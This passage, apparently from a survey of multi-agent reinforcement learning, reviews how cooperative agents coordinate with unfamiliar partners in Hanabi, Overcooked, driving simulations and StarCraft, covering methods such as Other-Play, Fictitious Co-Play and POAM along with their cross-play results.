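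The policy of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also had no recurrent memory. It reacted to the current positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and it learned to be careful with everyone because it could not identify the reckless drivers. This is closer to a policy that does well on average across many kinds of driver than to the adaptive car on the two-lane road. Memory may matter less in these tests because the nuPlan and Waymax scenarios last 8 to 14 seconds, which leaves little time to learn a driver's habits. A version with memory might still do better, especially on longer trips behind the same car.

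None of these tests included a person who could react to the trained car. A replayed human driver follows the recording whatever the car does, and a driver controlled by a formula always brakes by the same rule. A real driver might notice that a self-driving car always gives way and start cutting in front of it. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is still an open question how far performance with their simulated drivers will carry over to the road.

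## Hanabi and Overcooked: agents trained together meet new partners

In the card game Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked, all players earn the same reward, so a new partner has no motive to trick an agent or get in its way. Yet agents that score very well with copies of themselves often do badly with other partners. Self-play trains an agent as if its future partner were internal, so the copies settle on conventions that an external partner hasn't learned.

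Researchers measure how much worse agents do with new partners by using cross-play, which pairs agents from different training runs. Suppose a researcher trains 12 agents in separate runs of the same method and tests every pairing, producing a 12-by-12 grid of scores. The self-play score is the average of the 12 scores on the diagonal, where each agent plays with its own training partner, and the cross-play score is the average of the other 132. If the self-play score is much higher, the agents depend on conventions specific to their own training runs.

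### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without seeing the other's choice. If they pull the same lever, they earn its payoff, and otherwise they earn nothing. Nine identical levers pay 1 point each, and the tenth pays 0.9.

Self-play trains a pair of agents to pull the same 1-point lever, which gives a perfect score. The nine 1-point levers are interchangeable, so another training run may settle on a different one. If each run settles on one of the nine at random, agents from different runs match with probability 1/9 and score about 0.11 points on average. Agents that both pull the distinct lever always match and score 0.9, which is a tenth of a point less in self-play but about eight times as much in cross-play. The distinct lever would be the better choice with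 strangers at any reward above about 0.11.

Hu and colleagues study zero-shot coordination, in which designers separately build agents for a game they all know, and the agents must work together the first time they meet. The designers share no names or positions that could single out one of the identical levers. This rules out solutions such as both choosing the leftmost lever, which people might use to do better than 0.11.

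### Training with a relabelled partner

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, changes what self-play maximises. Write J(π¹, π²) for the team's expected reward when the players use policies π¹ and π². Self-play looks for the pair with the highest J. Other-Play looks for

π* = argmax_π E_φ[J(π¹, φ(π²))]

where φ is a randomly chosen symmetry, a relabelling of states, observations and actions that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine identical levers. An agent that always pulls the third lever then faces a partner that is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so it earns 1/9. No shuffle can move the distinct lever, because no other lever has its payoff, and a policy of pulling it earns 0.9.

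The designer trains agents this way by giving each player its own random relabelling at the start of every episode. Hu and colleagues also prove that if two designers share no labels and one uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too.

### Self-play and cross-play in Hanabi

Hanabi players hold their cards facing outward, so they see everyone's cards except their own. Together they build five stacks, one for each colour, from 1 to 5. Each correctly played card earns a point, for a maximum of 25. On each turn a player can play a card, discard one, or give a hint that points out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. Hints are limited, and the game ends after three misplayed cards.

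A hint alone conveys little, so strong teams give hints extra meaning. One of Hu and colleagues' self-play agents hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but an agent from a different training run interpreted the same hint as "play your second card".

The five colours are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 5! = 120 ways. Under Other-Play, one player's red may be the other's blue, so the pair cannot agree that red means "discard" and blue means "play". Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then a leading self-play method for Hanabi. They trained 12 agents in each of four ways, one for each combination of four network designs and three random seeds.

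| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look almost equally good in self-play. In cross-play, plain SAD collapses from nearly perfect games to about 2.5 points.

Card prediction is an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether a card is playable, safe to discard or unknown. It raised cross-play by more than Other-Play did, even though it doesn't use the colour symmetry. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to act on what the hints literally reveal. Other-Play left some private conventions in place. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't change this rule, because it treats them all alike. The simplest networks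 cooperated almost perfectly after Other-Play training, while more complex ones found more rules of this kind.

Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, then played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. With the Other-Play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. Each deck was used for one game with each agent, and the Other-Play agent won 15 of the 20 comparisons, tied two and lost three.

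The self-play agent in this test had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in random seed. With people it scored less than half that, even though the players kept the points they had earned before losing their last life. Good cross-play within one method is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will do with people. Hu and colleagues treat it as a necessary condition, which seems right. The Other-Play agent also scored lower with people, and its 15.75 is close to the average of about 15 that the paper cites for an earlier hand-written program designed for human partners.

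### What if the partner used another method?

Other-Play assumes that the other designers also prepared their agents for zero-shot coordination. The designers must still agree on a method for producing a policy, though no longer on the policy itself. That method is a more general kind of convention, and an external partner may not have adopted it.

In the lever game, this assumption does not have to hold for every partner. Suppose a share p of partners pull the distinct lever and the rest each pull one of the other nine at random. The distinct lever earns 0.9p on average and any other lever earns (1 − p)/9, so the distinct lever is better when p is above about 11%. But if every partner came from ordinary self-play, p would be 0 and the Other-Play agent would never score.

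Companies that agree to use Other-Play would still write their own code. To test whether this matters, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, built 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in details such as network type, number of layers and learning-rate schedule. They trained eight agents with each version on Yokai, a newer test game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi, and dropped the 11 versions that scored too low in self-play. Agents from the other 11 averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from a different one. This suggests that such coding details matter little, but one team chose all the variations. Separate companies might disagree about bigger things, such as which symmetries the game has.

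The designer has to supply those symmetries, and finding them automatically is computationally hard, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. They instead train agents in levels, starting from simple play, and each level learns to respond to the one below. Hu and colleagues had tried a version of this and never got above 2.5 points in cross-play. Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time and got results competitive with other methods, including when the agents played with a humanlike bot. This method would still fail in the lever game. With a partner that pulls levers at random, a 1-point lever earns 0.1 on average and the distinct lever only 0.09, so the next agent picks an arbitrary 1-point lever and the higher levels copy it.

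*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) also objects that people do not always settle on the choice that symmetry singles out, because they bring habits from earlier games and partners. Two friends who have always pulled the third lever will keep pulling it, and an agent has to learn their habit to coordinate with them.

### Stand-ins built from human games

A designer can build stand-ins for partners who have their own habits from records of their play. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) did this for Hanabi in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, using 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. Imitation alone works poorly in positions missing from the records, so they combined imitation of the recorded players with self-play, much as Cornelisse and Vinitsky had done for simulated drivers.

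The researchers made four stand-ins, two for each size of game, and kept them on a server so that nobody could train against them. Entrants register an experiment in advance, and their agent then plays 1,000 games with the stand-ins. Entrants get only 3,079 of the human games for training. People averaged 23.37 points in the two-player games in that sample, which gives a rough idea of what a good partner could achieve.

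Dizdarević and colleagues tested several existing approaches, including Off-Belief Learning, which discourages agents from using private signals, and an agent trained as a best response to models that imitate players. They also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, and a population method from Overcooked. They conclude that current methods have significant difficulty producing agents that play well with people in games with hidden information.

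The stand-ins represent a particular group of people, since all the recorded players used the H-group conventions, a large collection of techniques that hanab.live players learn and combine. An agent could master these and still confuse people who don't know them, such as members of a board game club. Because their networks have memory, the stand-ins respond to what happens during a game, but they do not change between games as a human partner might after a bad one.

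### Overcooked and the search for varied partners

Overcooked has no hidden cards, and its players usually see the whole kitchen, but they can still form incompatible habits. In Counter Circuit, a kitchen with a long counter in the middle, one self-play run produced cooks that circled clockwise and another produced anticlockwise ones. Agents from the two runs struggled to work together. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that ordinary self-play agents scored 287 points in self-play and 41 in cross-play in Coordination Ring, another standard kitchen. In Forced Coordination, where a counter separates the cooks and each needs the other, they scored 200 in self-play and 10 in cross-play.

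Carroll and colleagues studied this problem in Overcooked in 2019. They showed that agents trained by self-play did much worse with people than with copies of themselves. They then recorded pairs of people playing, trained a network to imitate them, and trained an agent as a best response to that network. This agent did better with human partners, but the method needed human data for each kitchen.

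In 2021 Strouse and colleagues replaced the human data with a varied set of simulated partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains many self-play agents from different random seeds and saves copies of each at several points during training. Agents from different seeds learn different conventions, and the earlier copies are less skilful. A final agent then trains with all of these partners and learns a policy that works well with them.

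This set may still be less varied than it looks, because separate self-play runs can converge on similar habits. Later methods reward the partners for being different from one another. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library from the University of Texas at Austin and Google, includes several of these methods. Best-Response Diversity (BRDiv) trains each partner together with its own best response, and rewards partners for doing well with that best response but badly with those of other partners. This can encourage sabotage, because a partner can look distinctive just by refusing to cook whenever its companion fails to perform a secret signal. An agent learns little from practising with such a partner. CoMeDi reduces this problem by also training partners in situations that arise halfway between two conventions, where they earn reward only by continuing to help.

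ROTATE creates new partners throughout training to expose the current agent's weaknesses. It rewards each new partner for high regret, the difference between what a best response would earn with that partner and what the current agent earns. A partner that no agent can do well with has low regret, so ROTATE is less likely to produce useless partners.

In most of these methods, each training partner sticks to one convention and the final agent learns to follow it. Sriraman and colleagues point out that such an agent will defer to a poor convention even if its partner could easily switch to a better one. For example, a new chef might go along with a colleague who usually carries ingredients across the room one at a time, even though the colleague would happily pass them over the counter. ConventionPlay adds training partners that can adapt to some conventions but not others, so the agent has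 to test what its partner can do before deciding whether to lead or follow. The resulting agents did better than those trained with earlier methods when paired with test partners that knew several conventions.

### Varying the kitchen instead

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) kept ordinary self-play but varied the environment. They began with a small grid where two agents start on opposite sides and earn a reward when they stand on different green squares. Both squares are equally far from both agents, so agents trained by self-play settle on arbitrary rules such as "red goes up, blue goes down". When the researchers moved the agents and squares at the start of every episode, such rules no longer worked. Agents trained this way scored 0.931 in cross-play on the original grid, which they had never seen. A perfectly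 responsive agent would score 0.955, because it needs three steps to reach its square.

For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. They trained each agent for 3 billion steps without using the five standard kitchens. In those five kitchens, the agents averaged 130.51 points in cross-play, more than agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play or with E3T, a self-play method that makes the training partner act partly at random. The agents from both of those methods had trained in the test kitchens, and they scored 0 in 100 newly generated ones.

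Jha and colleagues also tested the agents with 80 people in the two hardest standard kitchens. The cross-environment agents scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T, though people rated the cross-environment agents highest and bumped into them least often. The researchers think avoiding collisions is a general habit that helps in almost any kitchen. They add that an agent which gives way so readily may lose points when its human partner has a poor plan.

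Changing the environment removes only conventions that stop working when it changes. This would rule out "go to the upper square" but not "drive on the left". Cars could train on a billion road maps and still drive on different sides of the road in separate runs, because either rule works on every map. The kitchen generator rotates some layouts by 90 degrees, but a habit of always circling clockwise would still work after the rotation. High cross-play scores could then just mean that every run had picked the same direction. Jha and colleagues recognised this danger and also paired their agents with ones trained by other methods. In those pairings, their agents did about as well as agents from population methods.

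Kang and colleagues later repeated the comparison and obtained a less favourable result. Each cell in the table lists the self-play score, then the cross-play score.

| Training method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 158 / 32 | 287 / 41 | 253 / 187 | 200 / 10 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 103 / 107 | 159 / 166 | 224 / 227 | 128 / 140 |
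| Cross-environment cooperation | 82 / 52 | 203 / 175 | 221 / 219 | 112 / 81 |
| State blocking | 246 / 168 | 333 / 316 | 257 / 256 | 193 / 160 |

Fictitious Co-Play had the higher average cross-play score in three of these four kitchens, though only slightly in Cramped Room. It also used 30 million training steps, while the cross-environment agents used 3 billion. If Kang and colleagues kept the test kitchens out of the cross-environment agents' training, as the original method does, those agents had the harder task. Varying the environment worked better than varying the partners in the 2025 result, but not always in the 2026 result.

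State blocking, Kang and colleagues' own method, penalises training partners for going near a randomly chosen state, such as a particular spot in the kitchen, so they have to find another way to do the job. The main agent practises half the time with these partners and half with copies of itself, without being told which states its partners are avoiding. The benefit is clearest in a game where four agents must spread out to four different goals, which they can do in 24 ways. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 990 with copies of themselves but 77 in cross-play, compared with cross-play scores of 236 for Fictitious Co-Play and 957 for state blocking. Part of state blocking's lead may come from tuning, since the researchers adjusted its settings for each environment but used the published versions of the other methods.

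### Unfamiliar partners and unfamiliar positions

An agent can fail with a new partner even if no conventions clash. Suppose a cook has always circled clockwise in training. A partner coming the other way blocks its path and pushes it into a corner it has never visited, where its network hasn't learned what to do. A single-agent test that started the cook in that corner would have revealed the same weakness. The standard tests can therefore confuse poor coordination with poor coverage of the game's possible positions. Gessler and colleagues made this criticism in 2025, when they released a revised game called OvercookedV2, and *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) also explains it.

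The criticism applies to the cross-environment result. Training in millions of kitchens exposes an agent to a vast number of positions, so its better cross-play may come from knowing what to do anywhere in a kitchen. Jha and colleagues give a similar explanation. They found that ordinary self-play agents kept to a fixed route and could fail when a partner forced them off it, while the cross-environment agents had visited positions all over the kitchen. This robustness is useful for deploying a robot cook, but it does not help two agents choose between equally good plans when both already know the kitchen well.

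In OvercookedV2, each cook sees only part of the kitchen, the starting positions are random, and the recipe changes after every correct delivery. A wrong delivery loses points. Cooks therefore need to find out what their partner knows and is doing, and even an agent that has seen every starting position may have to guess.

In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied cooking games in which the partner often moves out of view. Their agent learns to predict where its partner is and what the partner will do next. With 12 unfamiliar partners, it scored 249.0 in an open kitchen, compared with 165.5 for the best earlier method. In the hardest layout, the lead shrank to 25.4 against 24.0. The researchers also changed the training partners, so the gain in the open kitchen does not come from prediction alone.

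### Scoring an agent when its partners differ in skill

A low team score can mean that the agent cooperates badly or that its partner is hopeless. To separate the two, researchers compare the team's score with the best score anyone could get with that partner. For an agent with policy π and a partner with policy μ, the score normalised by the best response is

J(π, μ) / J(BR(μ), μ)

where BR(μ) is the best response to μ. Suppose a slow cook can contribute to at most 60 points, and an agent earns 54 with that cook. Its normalised score is 0.90. If it earns 120 with a skilled cook who could have helped a better partner earn 240, its normalised score is only 0.50. The raw scores suggest that the agent cooperated better with the skilled cook, when in fact it wasted half of what that cook could offer.

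The denominator is the weak point, because nobody knows the exact best response in a complex game. *JaxAHT* estimated it by training a new agent with each test partner alone for 10 million steps, then testing all of these agents with every partner and keeping the highest score for each partner. Agents that had trained with varied partners still sometimes beat the estimate. *JaxAHT* suggests that some partners are hard to learn with from scratch, and that experience with other partners helps an agent learn.

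Underestimating the best possible score with a partner inflates the agent's normalised score. If researchers estimate the best score with the skilled cook at 150 instead of 240, an agent with 120 points scores 0.80 instead of 0.50. The error also gives that partner more weight in an average, because each additional point counts as 1/150 instead of 1/240. Before comparing methods, the team raised its estimates to the highest scores it had seen, but a normalised score near 1 still means only that an agent comes close to the best result so far. Estimation errors are a more serious problem for methods such as BRDiv and ROTATE, which use estimated best responses to decide which partners to create.

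### Methods compared with equal training

Published comparisons often give different methods different amounts of training and tuning, as the state-blocking study did. *JaxAHT* tried to remove this difference. It tested up to 140 settings of each method on each task, chose the best using one group of partners, and evaluated it with another. The tasks were two sizes of a foraging game, two Overcooked kitchens and a small version of Hanabi. Methods that create partners had 195 million training steps on most tasks and twice as many in the Coordination Ring kitchen, including the steps needed to make those partners.

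No method was best on every task. ROTATE, CoMeDi and Fictitious Co-Play were the strongest overall, and each was best on at least one task. Fictitious Co-Play did surprisingly well, given that its limitations had motivated many of the newer methods. The team suggests that earlier comparisons had controlled training less carefully. The same method could also do well or badly depending on its settings, so a designer with a fixed budget might gain as much from tuning a simple method as from adopting a newer one.

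The test partners came from hand-written rules, human data and reinforcement learning. Those trained by reinforcement learning included partners made by CoMeDi, BRDiv and ordinary self-play. An agent trained with CoMeDi partners may have an advantage with the CoMeDi test partners because they resemble its training partners, and an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play may have the same advantage with self-play partners. Giving all agents equal training does not remove this advantage.

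The team also tested whether an agent benefits from a separate component that models its partner. They compared PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with LIAM and MeLIBA, two methods that add such a component. All three used networks with memory, which can learn something about a partner even without that component. The three methods performed about equally in the foraging game. In the small version of Hanabi, LIAM and MeLIBA did much worse than PPO. In Overcooked, MeLIBA did much better than the other two, and LIAM beat PPO in one of the two kitchens.

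The likely explanation is that cooks have distinct roles. If one partner only fetches onions and another only delivers dishes, an agent needs to do a different job with each, and the team thinks an explicit summary of the partner helps the agent choose that job. When partners call for similar responses, the extra training objective adds little and can interfere with the objective of earning reward. This explanation is plausible for the five tasks, but the team did not test it by varying the roles within a single game.

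### Learning about a partner without further training

Jing and colleagues instead tested whether a large sequence model could infer a new partner's habits from the record of their games together. This approach, called in-context reinforcement learning, adapts the model's behavior through its input while its weights stay fixed. One method they tested, Algorithm Distillation, trains a transformer on records of other agents gradually learning to cooperate with particular partners, in the hope that it will learn to improve in the same way as a new record grows. Another, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, learns to predict an expert's action from examples of play with a partner.

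The training records came from 80 partners trained with reinforcement learning and contained about 150 million steps after filtering. The test partners followed hand-written rules and came in four types, from one that did almost nothing useful alone to one that could run much of the kitchen. Each partner stayed the same for 100 episodes, so the models had many chances to learn its habits.

Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer hardly learned. In familiar kitchens they averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points respectively, while an agent that acted at random averaged 7.4. In new kitchens they averaged 2.6 and 6.9, and the random agent 8.0. Scores did not rise over the 100 episodes. Longer records helped in some settings and larger models gave modest gains, but neither produced clear adaptation. Showing the model its partner's actions had mixed effects. A method called AMAGO, trained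 on the same records to maximise reward directly, averaged 8.3 in familiar kitchens and 3.4 in new ones.

Many of these scores reflect the partner more than the agent. In one ring-shaped kitchen, both transformer methods scored 0 with the two least capable types of partner, 12 with the third and 40 with the most capable. The random agent scored nearly the same with the last two, 10.4 and 38.8. The clearest evidence that the trained agents did harm comes from a different kitchen, where the transformer methods lost points with the least capable partner, through wrong deliveries or in some other way. They scored −18.0 and −23.4, while the random agent scored 0.

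Jing and colleagues report these results as raw points, which makes it hard to tell how much a good partner could have gained. A score of 40 is perfect if the most capable cook can earn 40 points almost unaided and nobody could help it earn more, but poor if a best response would earn 200. Normalised scores would distinguish the two cases. The flat results over 100 episodes are still informative in the kitchens where the agents lost points, because an agent that had learned anything useful about its partner could at least have stopped losing them.

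## StarCraft teams with some controlled and some uncontrolled agents

The Hanabi and Overcooked tests mostly pair one trained agent with one new partner. A warehouse operator or a carmaker would often have several of its own agents on a team, alongside some from other companies. In 2024 Wang and colleagues named this problem N-agent ad hoc teamwork. It covers every mix, from one internal agent with only external teammates, which is ordinary ad hoc teamwork, to a team of only internal agents. Training one agent for ordinary ad hoc teamwork and using copies of it can waste the advantage of controlling several agents.

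### How a mixed team forms

Suppose a box takes three robots to lift, and companies A and B both have robots in the warehouse. A's designer controls a pool of agents, C, and B supplies a pool of uncontrolled agents, U. Each episode begins with a sampling procedure, X(U, C), which picks a number N of at least 1, then draws N agents from C and the other M − N from U, where M is the size of the team. The designer wants the policies that earn the most on average over all the teams that might form:

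max_θ E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ], where the team comes from X(U, C(θ))

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the internal agents' networks, and rₜ is the whole team's reward at step t.

The designer does not control X, which can depend on the situation. For example, robots that carry heavy loads may tend to be near the loading dock. A policy that suits a lone robot may have a high average if A rarely sends more than one robot, but a low average if A usually sends two. The external agents share the team's reward and do not try to reduce it, though their behavior may conflict with that of the internal agents.

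### The one-bit game

Wang and colleagues use a very small game to show what a team can lose by copying. Each of three agents picks 0 or 1 without seeing the others' choices, and the team wins if exactly one of them picks 1. The outsiders each pick 1 with probability 1/3, which is the best probability for three identical agents that choose independently. If each picks 1 with probability p, the team wins with probability 3p(1 − p)², which peaks at 4/9 when p = 1/3.

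Now replace one outsider with an insider that picks 1 with probability q. The chance that exactly one of the two remaining outsiders picks 1 is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the insider then needs to pick 0. The chance that neither picks 1 is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the insider then needs to pick 1. The team therefore wins with probability

(1 − q) × 4/9 + q × 4/9 = 4/9

whatever q is. A lone insider can neither help nor harm this team.

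With two insiders that both use the same q, the team wins if one insider picks 1 and the outsider picks 0, or if both insiders pick 0 and the outsider picks 1:

2q(1 − q) × 2/3 + (1 − q)² × 1/3 = (1 − q)(1/3 + q)

The best q is 1/3, and the chance of winning is again 4/9, so the second insider has added nothing.

The insiders do better if they divide the roles. If one always picks 0 and the other picks 1 with probability r, the team wins with probability (1 − r) × 1/3 + r × 2/3, which rises to 2/3 when r = 1. No other plan beats this, because the insiders must guess the outsider's choice, and it picks 0 two-thirds of the time. With three insiders, the team wins every time if one always picks 1 and the others always pick 0.

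Copies of an agent trained as the only insider can win even less than 4/9 of the time. A lone insider wins equally often with any q, so training may leave it at any value. Two copies that always pick 0 win a third of the time, and two that always pick 1 never win. If every q is equally likely, the average is 1/3. The researchers ran the game for 25 rounds at 3 points per win, so two insiders with divided roles could expect 50 points. Agents that had trained together averaged 48.9. Copies of an agent trained as the only insider averaged 22.5, close to the 25 points expected from a random q.

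A single network can play both roles if its inputs include each agent's number, as they did in this experiment. Two identical agents with memory could also divide the roles by chance. Once one has picked 1 and the other 0, each can repeat its choice in later rounds, provided both know which teammate is the other insider. The limit of 4/9 therefore applies to identical agents that have nothing to tell them apart.

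### How POAM works

Wang and colleagues' algorithm, Policy Optimization with Agent Modeling (POAM), trains internal agents in teams with varying numbers of external agents. All the internal agents share one set of networks.

Each agent begins by summarising its teammates. A recurrent network called the encoder reads what the agent has observed and done so far in the episode, and outputs a list of numbers, e. During training, two more networks, the decoders, use e to predict what every teammate observes at that moment and which action it takes. The encoder and decoders learn by reducing the loss

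L = ‖ô − o‖² − log p(a)

where o is what the teammates actually observe, ô is the prediction, and p(a) is the probability that the decoder gave to their actual actions. If the decoder gave a teammate's action a probability of 0.5, the second term is 0.69 for that teammate, and if it gave 0.9, the term is only 0.11. To reduce the loss, the encoder has to keep whatever helps to predict the teammates. The simulator supplies their observations and actions for this purpose. At test time the agent needs only the encoder, which works from the agent's own history.

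The policy network takes the agent's own history and e and outputs a probability for each action. A separate value network uses the same inputs to estimate how much reward the team will earn in the rest of the episode. The training algorithm makes an action more likely if the team earns more than this estimate after it, and less likely if the team earns less.

The value network also learns from the outsiders' experience. Early in training, the outsiders usually play better than the internal agents, so their histories include successful play that the internal agents cannot yet produce. The policy network learns only from the internal agents' actions, because its update rule is very sensitive to data from other policies. An outsider's results depend on the next action it chooses, and an internal agent in the same position might choose differently. Even so, the extra data clearly improved results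 in both tasks where the researchers tested it.

### Predators and marines

The researchers tested POAM on five tasks. In the first, three predators chase a prey that follows a fixed policy, and the team earns a point for each step in which at least two predators touch the prey. The other four are battles from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, which is built on the strategy game StarCraft II. In 5v6, 8v9 and 10v11, a team of marines fights an enemy team with one more marine. In 3s5z, three Stalkers fight five Zealots. Each unit sees only its surroundings, and the team earns reward for damage, kills and victory, scaled to a maximum of 20. The game's built-in program controls the enemies in both training and testing, so the reduced game treats them as part of the environment.

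The researchers trained one full team of external agents with each of five standard algorithms. IQL and IPPO train each agent as a separate learner. VDN and QMIX combine the agents' individual value estimates into one for the team, and MAPPO gives the agents a shared value estimate during training. At the start of each episode, the researchers picked one of these teams at random, chose the number of internal agents, N, uniformly from 1 to M − 1, and filled the remaining places with members of that team.

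They also checked that the teams had learned different conventions. The table gives the scores of QMIX and MAPPO teams on their own, and their average scores when mixed with teams from the other four algorithms.

| Task | QMIX alone | QMIX mixed | MAPPO alone | MAPPO mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | 23.3 | 4.4 | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| 5v6 | 17.9 | 11.1 | 18.8 | 9.8 |
| 10v11 | 19.9 | 18.3 | 19.9 | 17.1 |

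Mixing agents from different training runs ruined performance in the chase task and reduced it seriously in 5v6, but only slightly in 10v11. The researchers had dropped several other tasks because teams from different training runs were too compatible. The results therefore come from tasks chosen because unfamiliar teammates cause problems in them, and these problems may be milder in cooperative tasks generally.

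They compared POAM with three alternatives. One used teams that had trained only by self-play. Another, IPPO-NAHT, trained in the same mixed teams as POAM but had no encoder or decoders. The third used copies of an agent that had trained with POAM's method as the only controlled agent on its team. With only one controlled agent, POAM is the same as LIAM, which is also in the *JaxAHT* comparison.

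After 20 million training steps, POAM had the highest scores in predator-prey, 5v6 and 3s5z. IPPO-NAHT generally learned more slowly but reached about the same level as POAM in 8v9 and 10v11. This is plausible because POAM's encoder only reworks the agent's own history, and IPPO-NAHT also has a recurrent network that can learn about teammates from that history, as the cooks in Mon-Williams and colleagues' study did.

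The lone-trained agent's results varied more. In 10v11, a team of ten copies scored 12.2, less than the 15.9 they averaged in mixed teams, while every outsider team scored at least 18.9 on its own. The designer's extra control seems to have made the team of copies worse. A likely reason is that nine skilled marines win most battles whatever the tenth does, so a lone learner gets little feedback about its own play, much like the lone insider in the one-bit game. But in 3s5z, three copies scored 20.2 on their own and 19.1 in mixed teams, so copying caused no such drop. With only three Stalkers, each one's play matters a great deal, and they may have less need to divide roles.

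### How unfamiliar were the new teammates?

The main results come from tests with teammates that the internal agents had trained with. Both POAM and IPPO-NAHT scored lower with new teams, but POAM kept a significant lead in predator-prey, 5v6 and 3s5z, and a smaller one in the other two battles.

These "unseen" teammates came from the same five algorithms, run again with different random seeds. They had trained for the same task with the same reward, so they differed from the familiar teams only in the conventions they had learned. In a stricter test, the researchers trained the internal agents alongside MAPPO, QMIX and IQL teams, then tested them with IPPO and VDN teams. POAM again generally did better than IPPO-NAHT. But each new algorithm closely resembled one used in training, since IPPO and MAPPO are both versions of PPO, and VDN and QMIX both combine individual values into a team value.

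None of these tests included a person, a hand-written program or an agent built by another group. *JaxAHT* identifies this as a general weakness of the field. Researchers have no standard set of test teammates, so they make their own, often without checking much how varied they are. Wang and colleagues did check variety, but only among teams they had trained themselves. The JaxAHT library's creators have also released records of 1,299 foraging games played by 180 people, which could be used to build less familiar teammates.

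The outsiders in each episode also came from a single trained team, so they knew one another's conventions. At a real crossroads, the other cars might come from three manufacturers. *PACT* (2025) addresses this case by putting internal agents with two groups of outsiders unfamiliar with each other, in predator-prey and StarCraft. In *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (2026), robots chase evaders alongside partners that were each trained with a different algorithm. These partners can join or leave during an episode, so an internal agent cannot rely on identifying its teammates only once.

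### One network for the whole internal group

POAM's agents learn together but act separately, each using only its own observations. *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses one transformer to choose actions for the whole internal group. The method, MAT-NAHT, takes in the recent observations and actions of every internal agent and picks their next actions in a fixed order, so each choice can depend on the earlier ones. In the one-bit game, the transformer could pick 1 for the first agent and then, given that choice, pick 0 for the second.

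Choosing actions one agent at a time also avoids the exponential growth in joint actions, because eight agents require only eight small choices. A transformer can handle sequences of different lengths, so the same network works for any number of internal agents.

The researchers tested MAT-NAHT only in the battle between Stalkers and Zealots. They compared it with a version of POAM whose value network also saw the observations of all the internal agents. MAT-NAHT did better with all five types of test teammate and needed less than half as many training steps to converge. Removing its record of past steps lowered its scores, probably because agents can rarely tell from a single moment what kind of teammates they have.

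The comparison favours MAT-NAHT in that its internal agents pool their observations while they act, whereas POAM's agents pool theirs only in training. Some of the gain may therefore come from the shared observations rather than the transformer, and the experiment does not separate the two. MAT-NAHT could be used for warehouse robots on a reliable network, but not for robots that lose contact with one another.

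### Learning from the outsiders' histories

An internal agent's policy cannot use outsiders' observations because the agent has no access to them. The value network, or critic, can use them because the designer discards it after training. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* compares a critic given only the internal agents' histories with a joint critic that is also given the outsiders' histories.

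The benefit is easiest to see in the paper's example, a game for two insiders and four outsiders. Each agent picks 0 or 1, and the team earns a point if all six match. The outsiders adopt one of two habits at random for the whole episode. With the first, each picks 0 with probability 0.9, and with the second, each picks 1 with probability 0.75. The insiders cannot see the outsiders' choices. Suppose the insiders currently both pick 0 in 80% of rounds and both pick 1 in the rest. They then earn 0.525 points a round with the first habit and 0.067 with the second, for an average of 0.296.

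When the insiders pick 0, they earn an average of 0.656 points if the outsiders follow the first habit and 0.004 if they follow the second, or 0.330 overall. This is 0.034 points better than the insiders' usual play, so training should make them pick 0 more often. But this small advantage is hard to detect because the result of a round depends far more on the outsiders' habit than on the insiders' choice.

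The ordinary critic compares every result with 0.296, so a win counts as +0.704 and a loss as −0.296. The joint critic can infer the habit from the outsiders' past choices, so its baseline is 0.525 for the first kind of outsider and 0.067 for the second. A win with the first kind then counts as only +0.475, and a loss with the second kind as −0.067. The average advantage is 0.034 with either critic, because the insiders choose without seeing the outsiders' histories and so cannot favour 0 when the habit suits it. The variance of the estimates is much lower with the joint critic, at 0.124 instead of 0.221.

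The joint critic can also make an estimate noisier. Suppose the insiders pick 0 in only 20% of rounds. The second habit is now better for their usual play, but the first is still better for picking 0. Comparing a rare 0 with what the insiders usually earn then exaggerates the differences between habits, and the variance rises from 0.221 to about 0.265. (The paper gives 0.281, but its own figures add up to 0.265.)

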